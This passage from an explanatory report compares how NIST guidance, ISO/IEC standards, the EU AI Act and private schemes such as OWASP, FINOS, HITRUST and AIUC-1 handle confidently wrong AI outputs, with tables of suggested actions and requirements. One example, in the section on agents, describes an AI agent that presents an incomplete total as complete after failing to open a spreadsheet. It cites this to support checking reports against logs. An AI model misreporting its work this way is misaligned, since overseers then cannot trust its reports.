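NIST also warns that a system may invent reasoning or citations that seem to justify its answer, which can lead people to trust it more. Kim and colleagues later found this effect with explanations, and Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations.

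NIST explains in a footnote why it avoids "hallucination". Some commenters objected that this word and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, which the profile treats as a risk in itself. NIST's draft gave a fuller version of the objection, saying that the words imply consciousness and an intention to deceive. "Confabulation" also has human associations, since doctors use it for patients with memory disorders who fill the gaps with false memories. But those patients believe what they are saying, so the word doesn't suggest lying.

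### Eighteen actions out of 212

The profile contains 212 suggested actions, and 18 of them carry the Confabulation tag.

| Function | Suggested actions | Tagged Confabulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 58 | 3 |
| Map | 39 | 0 |
| Measure | 72 | 10 |
| Manage | 43 | 5 |
| Total | 212 | 18 |

The most important of the three under Govern is probably GV-1.3-002, the second action under subcategory 1.3. NIST suggests that an organisation set minimum performance thresholds and use them in deciding whether to deploy. The shop that can tolerate an error rate of 2% would write this figure down before testing the assistant, and would postpone the launch if the assistant exceeded it. The figure should come before the test because people who have spent a year building something will be tempted to accept whatever error rate the test produces.

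GV-5.1-002 is about telling users what to expect before they start using a system, especially where the risks are significant. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes would arguably satisfy it, but the experiments on warnings suggest that the shop would do better to tell people which questions the assistant tends to get wrong.

GV-4.1-001 recommends policies for continually improving how the organisation measures risk, and names several techniques for explaining a model's outputs. MS-2.9-001, under Measure, recommends applying much the same techniques and documenting the results. In one technique, occlusion, a tester removes part of the input and checks whether the output changes. If the shop deletes the warranty passage from the prompt and the assistant still gives the same answer about the warranty, the model probably wasn't relying on the passage. The test doesn't establish whether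 the answer is true. Some of the other techniques, such as gradient-based attribution, require access to the model's internals, which a deployer that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

These are the ten actions under Measure, with the six that concern the quality of testing first.

| Action | What NIST suggests |
| --- | --- |
| MS-2.3-001 | Consider benchmark results when choosing a model to fine-tune (train further) or combine with retrieval |
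| MS-2.3-002 | Evaluate claims about a model's abilities with empirically validated methods |
| MS-2.3-004 | Use a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's Dioptra |
| MS-2.5-001 | Don't extrapolate from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests |
| MS-2.13-001 | Show that each metric captures what it is supposed to, and estimate its error |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios |
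| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations in outputs, both before launch and during monitoring |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors when something goes wrong |
| MS-2.9-001 | Apply explanation techniques and document the results |
| MS-3.2-001 | Set up a process for identifying new risks, and consult outsiders |

NIST's advice on testing is good, and organisations often ignore it. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow assessments, as a deployer would if it read about a 4% hallucination rate on news summaries and expected the same rate on its own contracts. NIST also warns that a model that passes an exam designed for people, such as a professional licensing test, may still be unreliable in that profession.

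An organisation that followed MS-2.13-001 would catch a subtler mistake, such as reading AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as the share of answers that are wrong. The action also calls for an estimate of statistical error, which would show the organisation how little it can conclude from a test set of fifty cases, like the one in HALO's insurance example.

Of NIST's suggested actions, MS-2.5-003 most directly addresses false citations like those in the consultants' reports. But it calls for checking citations during testing and monitoring, so an organisation could follow it by occasionally checking a sample of a system's citations, without looking up every reference in a report before publishing it. A small sample could easily have missed all the false citations in South Africa's draft policy. NIST also doesn't specify whether verifying a citation means confirming that the source exists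 or reading it to see whether it supports the claim.

The five actions under Manage mostly apply after launch. In MG-4.1-002, NIST suggests that organisations set up procedures for monitoring deployed systems and evaluate whether those procedures work. In MG-4.3-002, it suggests keeping records of errors, negative impacts and near-misses, such as an invented source that a reviewer catches in time. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some AI errors before the firm delivered its 2025 report, and a log of these might have prompted somebody to check the rest more thoroughly.

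Under MG-3.2-009, which complements the launch threshold, an organisation should retrain or retire a pre-trained model that performs outside defined limits. MG-2.2-009 concerns the responsible use of synthetic data, and its connection to confabulation isn't obvious.

The remaining suggestion, MG-4.1-004, recommends active learning to find cases where the model fails. In active learning, software selects the examples that people should label next, commonly those the model is least sure about. That rule would tend to skip confidently wrong outputs, so an organisation that follows this suggestion should also label a random sample, or use a selection rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

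### Useful actions under other tags

Some of NIST's most relevant advice on confidently wrong outputs is in actions that don't carry the Confabulation tag, so an organisation that looks only at that tag will miss it. Organisations might well search this way, because in the April draft NIST planned to put the actions online and make them searchable by keyword and risk.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Tag |
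| --- | --- | --- |
| MP-2.3-001 | Compare outputs with known correct answers | Information Integrity |
| MP-2.3-003 | Fact-check what the system generates | Information Integrity |
| GV-3.2-003 | Define acceptable use, including which queries the system should refuse | Human-AI Configuration |
| MS-2.3-003 | Share test results with those who can approve a release | Human-AI Configuration |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls are effective | Human-AI Configuration |
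| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for deactivating the system | Information Security |

NIST uses "Information Integrity" for the risk that generative AI makes misleading content easier to produce and spread. "Human-AI Configuration" covers problems in how people and systems work together, including automation bias. The division makes some sense, since a false output does harm only when somebody believes it or passes it on. But fact-checking is an obvious remedy for false content, so leaving it untagged looks like an oversight.

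The guidance on responsibility has the same problem. Govern 2.1 covers clear roles and lines of communication, and Govern 3.2 covers roles in overseeing AI systems. Each has five suggested actions, and none of the ten carries the Confabulation tag. A reader who filters by tag learns that somebody should set a threshold for launch, but not who sets it or who can overrule it. NIST does list "AI actor tasks" under almost every table, such as "Governance and Oversight" or "Domain Experts", but these describe kinds of work and don't assign decisions to anyone.

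Map 2.2 has a different gap. Its heading calls for documenting a system's knowledge limits, which would be a natural place for advice on abstention, but both actions under it are about where data comes from and how the system interacts with outside networks. This is probably because NIST limited the working group behind the profile to four topics: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how it has changed). NIST acknowledges that the actions mainly address these topics and that it may add others later.

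NIST's term "confabulation" doesn't cover confidently wrong outputs from systems that don't generate content. If a hospital's X-ray classifier confidently labels a shoe as pneumonia, the hospital can still use NIST's general framework, under which it should show that the system is valid, reliable and able to fail safely beyond its knowledge limits. But the 18 actions are for generative AI, so a hospital that also has an AI note-taking tool may end up managing the same kind of failure under two different headings.

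### Should NIST have set a number?

The profile sets no maximum error rate for any use, so an organisation follows the suggestion in GV-1.3-002 whether it sets its threshold at 2% or 20%. NIST doesn't rank the actions either, so a small company with time for only three can't tell from the tables that checking citations will probably do more good than exploring synthetic data. In the April draft, NIST asked whether it could combine or condense actions, and the section containing them shrank from about 52 pages to about 35 in the final version.

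Not choosing a number is reasonable because any single limit would be far too strict for some uses or far too lax for others. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are, and both depend on the use. With $4 reviews, the shop's limit would rise from 2% to 20% if a released error cost only $20, and fall to 0.004% if it cost $100,000.

NIST also describes the science of AI measurement as generally immature and considers the scale and impact of confabulations hard to estimate. A numerical limit needs an agreed test and denominator, because the same answers can yield very different error rates. If NIST had set a limit without specifying the denominator, vendors would have chosen the one that gave the lowest error rate. Models also change quickly, so a limit based on what was achievable in July 2024 could now be too easy to meet.

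These arguments justify letting each organisation set its own threshold, but not leaving open how it does so. NIST could have recommended that every threshold come with the test behind it, the denominator, the sample size and the name of the person who approved it. A low-risk user could still have chosen 20%, but a customer or auditor could have seen what the 20% meant. NIST could also have marked a few actions to start with. Because the whole profile is voluntary, an organisation can currently pick the easiest suggestions and say it follows NIST.

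### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But NIST still listed the profile on its framework page in June 2026, where it also announced that it was revising the underlying framework. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have published a new version of either document, so the 18 actions from July 2024 are still the current ones.

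In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The instruction names the framework rather than the profile. If NIST also applied it to the profile, it would have to rewrite the Information Integrity risk, whose definition mentions misinformation campaigns. The fact-checking actions are tagged with that risk. Moving them to confabulation, whose definition doesn't mention misinformation, would protect them and make them easier to find.

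NIST's newer documents can be hard to recognise because they use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones used "AI". *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page updated in September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

Some of NIST's new work could help with testing. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers can't see the questions in advance, they can't train their models on them, and buyers get a more independent check on vendors' claims. The evaluation would still test only the model, not the buyer's whole system. In late November the agency also asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI improves what people can do, and researchers usually measure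 it by comparing people with and without the AI. Similar comparisons could show how often people accept a system's wrong answers, although this isn't the guide's stated subject.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, concerns what to do after something goes wrong. It announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its definition of an incident includes harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, so it could cover a confidently wrong output that hurts someone. The topics for future work include collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Deloitte and its client would have benefited from agreed rules on both. But the report is a collection of participants' views and doesn't yet provide guidance for organisations.

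The profile mentions autonomous agents only in a list of security threats. NIST (2026) published a draft in November that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December, but it classifies attacks on them and ways to limit the damage. Agents can also give wrong results without being attacked, for example by failing to open one of five spreadsheets and presenting the total as complete. None of the 18 actions specifically recommends comparing an agent's final report with the log of what it did, so deployers have to add that check themselves.

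## What do ISO standards and EU law require?

NIST doesn't certify anyone for following its advice. An organisation that wants an outside auditor to confirm how it manages AI can use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The EU's AI Act will also make accuracy and human oversight legal requirements for some systems. Neither the standard nor the Act sets a maximum rate of wrong answers.

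### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, IEC, write standards through committees of national members. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Its main clauses require an organisation to identify its role in each AI system, set a policy and objectives, assess risks, monitor results, audit itself and correct problems.

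Annex A adds 38 controls. These are the ones that bear most on confidently wrong outputs, applied to the online shop's assistant.

| Control | Subject | What the shop might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.3.2 | Roles and responsibilities | Name the person who approves a release and the person who can switch off warranty questions |
| A.5.2 to A.5.5 | Impact assessment | Work out what happens to customers who act on a wrong answer |
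| A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation | Define the tests for the assistant and the criteria for using them |
| A.6.2.6 | Operation and monitoring | Keep measuring performance after launch, and plan repairs and updates |
| A.6.2.8 | Event logs | Log what the assistant does, at least while it is in use |
| A.8.2 | Information for users | Tell customers which answers to double-check |
| A.9.4 | Intended use | Make sure staff use the assistant only for the tasks it is meant for |
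| A.10.3 | Suppliers | Check that the model's developer fits the shop's own rules for AI |

The control on intended use is relevant to Deloitte's 2025 report because the client had agreed to an AI tool for analysing code, but staff then used AI to complete citations.

An organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need. It lists the ones it considers necessary in a "statement of applicability" and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The management system can also cover just one part of a company, so a company's certificate may apply to only one product team. A buyer should ask for both the scope of the management system and the statement of applicability.

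The standard also leaves the organisation to set its own objectives, so a certificate is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose one shop sets a limit of 2% wrong answers and measures 5%, while another sets a limit of 20% and measures 15%. If the first shop ignores the overrun, an auditor can record a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unmet requirement. The second shop gives three times as many wrong answers but has met its own limit. An auditor could challenge it for not explaining why 20% is acceptable, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to apply.

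ISO/IEC 42001 leaves even the choice of what to measure largely to the organisation. It uses "performance" for the results of both AI systems and the management system, so a careless company could report that all its staff had finished their AI training and never find out how many errors its reviewers miss. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

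Still, the process has some value. The standard defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity and preventing it from happening again. To meet this requirement after its 2025 report, Deloitte would have had to find out whether its reviewers had followed the procedure. When a similar problem appeared in Western Australia a year later, an auditor would have had good reason to ask what the firm had changed.

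Two other standards cover parts of this process in more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing an AI system's impact. Neither is written for certification. A risk assessment usually starts from the organisation's own objectives, while an impact assessment starts from the people affected, so the two can identify different losses from the same error. For example, a wrong warranty answer might cost the shop $200 in refunds and staff time, while the customer might have thrown away a $900 electric bicycle that the warranty covered.

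### ISO's unfinished work on hallucination

ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI in general. The committee behind it has two unfinished projects specifically on generative AI.

The first is an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard that supplies many of the terms in ISO/IEC 42001. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), closed in November 2025. The draft adds definitions of "large language model", "prompt", "token" and other terms, but not of "hallucination". The word does appear in the text, in a statement that retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind grounding, "helps to mitigate hallucinations". The technique does reduce them, but it doesn't eliminate them.

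In April 2024, the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) planned to publish the amendment by 26 October 2026. That date has passed, and a European listing now gives 17 March 2027.

The second project, TS 25568, is a technical specification on the risks of generative AI. An early working draft from 2024, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, includes the objective that generated content should be "truthful and correct" and should avoid hallucinations. The draft takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, which doesn't define hallucination, so it would advise organisations to avoid something undefined unless the committee adds a definition to one of the two documents.

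The same objective also calls for content to match "mainstream social values". It would be better to separate this from accuracy, because an answer can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The heading refers to accuracy "matching expectation" but doesn't specify whose expectation counts or how to measure it. Nothing under the objective requires a system to express doubt or abstain.

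The working draft also contrasts generative AI with older systems, which it suggests can "simply fail to make a decision" when their training data is poorly labelled. Some older systems can do this, but the X-ray classifier that labels a shoe as pneumonia always gives an answer.

The draft's table of stakeholders is more useful, because it divides up the problem by stage. This is a shortened version.

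| Stage | Sources of risk | Stakeholders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and development | Training data, algorithm, labelling, human feedback | Data provider, foundation model developer, fine-tuned model developer |
| Verification and validation | Test data and how testers use it | AI developer, AI evaluator, AI auditor |
| Operation, input | What users type and what the system retrieves | AI provider, data provider, AI customer |
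| Operation, output | Generated content, malicious use, lack of transparency | AI provider, regulators |

ISO defines an "AI provider" as an organisation that offers an AI platform, product or service. The shop is a provider because it offers the assistant to its customers. A consultancy whose staff use somebody else's chatbot is a customer, a role the table lists under input but not output.

This division is odd for false citations, because the consultancy is the only party that sees the invented book before it goes into the report. The vendor and the regulator have almost no chance of catching it. According to the draft's introduction, it is inefficient to make people responsible for risks they can't control. By the same reasoning, people who can control a risk should be on the list. It is also unclear what being on the list means, since the section heading refers to stakeholders "responsible"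 for addressing risks, but the table's title refers to stakeholders "facing" them.

In the working draft, the parts on analysing risks, treating them and choosing controls were still only headings. The committee may have since filled these in and rewritten the rest. ISO/IEC registered the start of a ballot on a committee draft on 8 May 2026, the latest stage listed on ISO's project page. The specification must pass more stages before publication. It will give guidance, so organisations are unlikely to receive a certificate for following it.

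### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A software company that builds a CV-sorting tool on another firm's language model and sells it under its own brand is the tool's provider, even though it didn't train the model. The employer that uses the tool is the "deployer".

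CV-sorting tools are among the uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. For these systems, four articles bear directly on confidently wrong outputs.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This is firmer than NIST's suggestion that organisations set minimum thresholds, because the deployer gets a figure it can hold the provider to. But the Act doesn't define "appropriate" or specify which metrics to use.

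The choice of metric can matter more than the figure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is right about the 950 unsuitable applicants, so its accuracy is 95%. A second tool finds 40 of the 50 suitable people and wrongly passes 60 of the others. It makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 93%, but it is the only one an employer could use. An employer should also ask what share of suitable applicants each tool misses, which is 100% for the first and 20% for the second. For a system that writes text, the provider also has to decide what counts as an error and whether to include questions the system declined to answer.

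Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the accuracy that the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the tool does worse on CVs translated from another language, the employer should find that in the instructions. Where applicable, the provider must also include information that helps the deployer interpret the output. If the tool labels an applicant "92% match", the provider arguably has to explain whether 92% is a tested probability or just a score. But the article doesn't mention calibration, and a provider might read it less strictly.

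Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Awareness alone probably won't help much, since planted errors lowered the scores of even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The powers to override and stop the system seem more useful, but a reviewer has to notice an error before using them.

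The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition on camera footage. Under Article 14, a deployer generally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. As with automated checks, a second person adds little if both mistake the same lookalikes for a match.

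Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The employer with the CV tool must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months may be too short, because confident errors can take longer to surface. KPMG's report was online for about eight months before the firm withdrew it.

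Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Ben Green's objection that oversight policies often give false reassurance therefore applies to the Act too. A deployer could address it by planting known errors in the overseers' queue and recording how many they catch. Neither article prevents this, and the duty to provide "necessary support" is a decent argument for giving overseers enough time.

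### Why most chatbots escape these articles

All four articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs independent safety approval under EU law, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission gives examples such as robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and credit scoring, and adds that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. A system with a use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task.

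The hospital's X-ray classifier would generally count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The shop's assistant wouldn't, and neither would a chatbot that office workers use to draft documents. The hospital's AI note-taking tool might count, depending on what its provider sells it for.

In the EU, an AI system that a public authority uses to decide whether to reduce somebody's benefits is high-risk, but a chatbot that a consultant uses to finish the footnotes of a report about such a system, as in the welfare case, is not. This is so even though the report may influence how the authority treats thousands of people. The Act also lists several police uses, such as judging the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation, but these would probably not include a general assistant that officers consult for a match safety assessment, as in the case of the invented football match.

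This happens because the Act regulates AI systems by their intended use. That approach spares a shop using a low-risk tool the paperwork required for high-risk systems, and regulators couldn't realistically inspect every office chatbot. But people can base important decisions on a false statement from a low-risk tool, and the Act's categories don't account for that.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a personnel manager starts using the office chatbot to rank CVs, the employer may have become the provider of a recruitment system without realising it. It would then have to state an accuracy figure for a model it didn't build. An internal rule on permitted uses is an inexpensive safeguard against this.

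Some lighter duties apply to ordinary chatbots. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must document what their models can and can't do, and give this documentation to the companies that build on them. These rules could help a careful deployer, but they don't require any particular level of accuracy.

Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It used to require them to take measures to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this to a duty to take measures that help staff develop AI literacy. The stated reason was that the stricter duty didn't suit all organisations and burdened small firms in particular. The loss may be small, given how little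 general training protected the doctors, but the stricter duty was one of the few that covered a consultancy using a chatbot.

Other EU laws, such as those on product liability and data protection, can apply to a chatbot that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have started to apply.

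| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

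Providers got an extra 16 months to comply for the listed uses and an extra year for the regulated products. So as of December 2026, no provider is legally required to declare how accurate its system is under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A buyer can still require this in a contract.

The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The Omnibus clarified who benefits from this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers of systems built on language models will have to consider whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. There is a good case that it can be, since Claude Opus 4.6's citations supported fewer of its claims than the previous version's did.

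### A European standard is not always a harmonised one

The EU leaves much of the technical detail behind terms like "appropriate accuracy" to standards bodies. The Commission asks the European organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

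The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. The Omnibus gives the delay as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected.

One standard, EN 18286, is now finished, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the EU AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have such a system. The standard came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management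 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. CEN approved the text unchanged on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. But CEN's adoption doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission hasn't published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal for that purpose.

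| Standard | Subject | European standard | Presumption of conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Managing AI in any organisation | Yes, since March 2026 | No |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for AI providers | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes, for quality management |
| Standards on accuracy and human oversight | Detail for Articles 14 and 15 | Still in development | Not yet |

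An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act, although a vendor could truthfully advertise it as a certificate for "the European standard on AI management" and a buyer could easily take it as proof. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office had found gaps between the ISO standard and the adopted Act by May 2024. One likely difficulty is that they treat risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, and lets the organisation choose its objectives. The Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the organisation's objectives. A certified company may have done much of the work that EN 18286 requires, but it would have to check where the two standards differ.

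EN 18286 is also about processes. A provider could follow it fully, with documented tests and a named person in charge of them, and still sell a system that isn't accurate enough for Article 15. The presumption of conformity wouldn't extend to Article 15, because the standard covers only quality management.

Standards that could specify how to measure accuracy or what counts as effective oversight were still in development in October 2026. If they aren't finished before December 2027, providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems will have to choose their own accuracy metrics and defend them to regulators. By October, the Commission had not even requested standards for developers of general-purpose models. It instead points them to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

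## How do audit and certification schemes compare with NIST and ISO?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show how often a product gives wrong answers, and the EU's accuracy rules won't apply before December 2027. Organisations that want something more specific can use advice from auditors, security specialists, financial firms and the government of Singapore. They can also look for certificates from two private schemes, HITRUST and AIUC-1.

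### Planning for wrong answers

The simplest advice comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems. In a blog post about the AI incidents of 2025, ISACA recommends designing every high-impact AI system on the assumption that it "will sometimes be confidently wrong". An organisation that accepts this needs logs, version control, validation checks and a clear way for an accountable person to catch and override outputs.

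An online shop that made this assumption about its support agent would have to decide before launch who checks the answers and how a customer can reach a person. But the advice is one paragraph in a blog post that doesn't define "high-impact", and nobody can earn a certificate for following it. ISACA sells training and professional qualifications to auditors, so it benefits when organisations decide that their AI needs auditing.

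OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* is the ninth entry in a list of ten security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The entry defines misinformation as false or misleading information that appears credible. This is broader than NIST's confabulation and includes, for example, an agent's report that leaves out a failed step.

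In an earlier edition, OWASP's *LLM09* called the risk "Overreliance" and the false content "hallucination or confabulation." The new title emphasizes the system that produces the error rather than the person who believes it. That change seems right, given how often people in experiments accepted wrong answers.

OWASP suggests eight kinds of remedy, including grounding, automatic validation of key outputs, clearer labels and user training. It doesn't rank them, although the evidence for them varies a lot. For example, giving a model the right reference text helps considerably, while general warnings to users do little.

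Companies that sell security products help fund this work. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* describes the company as a Gold Sponsor of the project. In its undated paper *Securing the Future*, the company wrote that its product addressed nine of the ten risks and that it was still developing tools for misinformation. That gap isn't surprising, because misinformation is hard to filter. A filter can recognise a leaked password by its format, but an invented refund policy looks like any other reply unless the filter has the real policy to compare it with.

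### Testing before launch

Financial firms have their own free guide, FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), which catalogues the risks of generative AI and ways to reduce them. Its third version came out in October. FINOS is the financial services branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. FINOS (2024) announced NVIDIA and the credit-rating company Moody's as members when it released the first draft. NVIDIA sells AI chips, so it gains if the guide makes banks more comfortable with AI.

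FINOS warns in the guide that there is no reliable way to remove hallucination and that systems with retrieval still hallucinate. In one hypothetical example, a customer asks a banking chatbot for their last five transactions, and the chatbot makes up a payment to a merchant that doesn't exist.

FINOS recommends acceptance testing before launch. For a chatbot with retrieval, the bank loads a test database with known facts, asks a wide variety of questions and uses software to check each reply for the right information. The software doesn't require an exact sentence, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. FINOS expects these systems to pass fewer than 100% of their tests and doesn't set a pass rate. But it wants business, risk and compliance staff to agree on the criteria in advance, and a designated business owner to sign off on the result.

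Singapore's guidance covers a wider range of organisations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, drew on tests of real applications by more than 30 companies. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, published the results of that pilot, according to MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary and covers five risks, the first of which is "hallucination and inaccuracy". The definition includes false output about "specific sources like company policies", so it covers an invented refund rule.

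The kit recommends starting with output testing, in which the tester treats the application as a black box, asks it questions as a user would and marks the replies. Some questions should fall outside what the application knows, to check whether it makes up answers. If the results are poor, the tester uses component testing to look for the cause inside the system. Suppose output testing finds that a shop's AI support agent gets 8% of refund questions wrong. Component testing might show that in most of those cases the search never retrieved the refund page, so the shop would know to fix the search before paying for a better model.

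IMDA says no single baseline could apply to all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation therefore sets its own threshold. The kit also recommends ready-made benchmarks for some common cases, but the ones for hallucination cover only Singapore's law and general facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia, and all of these were still in development in January 2026. A shop has to write its own test questions about refunds, since no public benchmark contains its refund policy.

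Organisations can also pay outsiders to test their AI systems. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing company Resaro, describes its work with IMDA and Singapore Airlines on the airline's search assistant. Resaro argues that outside testers can find blind spots, which is plausible, although Resaro sells such tests.

### What the certificates cover

HITRUST, a US company best known for certifying data security in health care, lists confabulation among its AI security threats and defines it almost exactly as NIST does. It deliberately avoids the term "hallucination" because it considers hallucination often a useful feature of these systems and confabulation almost always unwanted. It treats the result of confabulation as a loss of integrity, the security term for information that is no longer accurate.

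The requirements HITRUST links to this threat include threat modelling, an inventory of AI systems in use, model cards (short documents describing a model's purpose and limitations), and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Of these, only red teaming involves looking at the system's answers. HITRUST charges for its assessments, so it profits when customers demand them from suppliers.

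AIUC-1 deals with wrong answers much more directly. It is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents. The July 2026 version appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. These requirements are the most relevant to confidently wrong outputs.

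| Requirement | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| C002 | Test internally before launch, and again for changes that need formal approval |
| D001 | Put safeguards against hallucinated outputs in place |
| D002 | Have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months |
| E003 | Write a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss |
| E004 | Decide which changes need approval and who approves them |
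| E015 | Log the system's activity and outputs |

The safeguards suggested under D001 include fact-checking tools, flags on uncertain answers and citations for factual claims. None of the examples has the agent decline to answer. Citations alone are also a weak safeguard, since tests of research agents found many links that led to a relevant page but didn't support the claim.

The outside tests are therefore the more valuable requirement. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a page in myctrl.tools' catalogue of controls, lists D002 as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. An auditor would expect a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems. But D002 doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate. A company whose agent fails 10% of the test questions has to document this and track the repair, but D002 doesn't require it to withdraw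 the agent.

The failure plan under E003 covers only hallucinations that cause customers "substantial" financial loss, and AIUC doesn't define "substantial" in the requirement. One false promise of a $180 refund probably wouldn't qualify, but a thousand of them might. A company should decide in advance whether to count losses per customer or in total.

HITRUST and AIUC also cover invented software packages, whose names attackers can register. HITRUST includes them under confabulation, while AIUC puts them under security and suggests checking that a package exists before adding it to generated code. As with NIST's tags, someone who searches only for "hallucination" would miss this check.

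### Who profits from AIUC-1?

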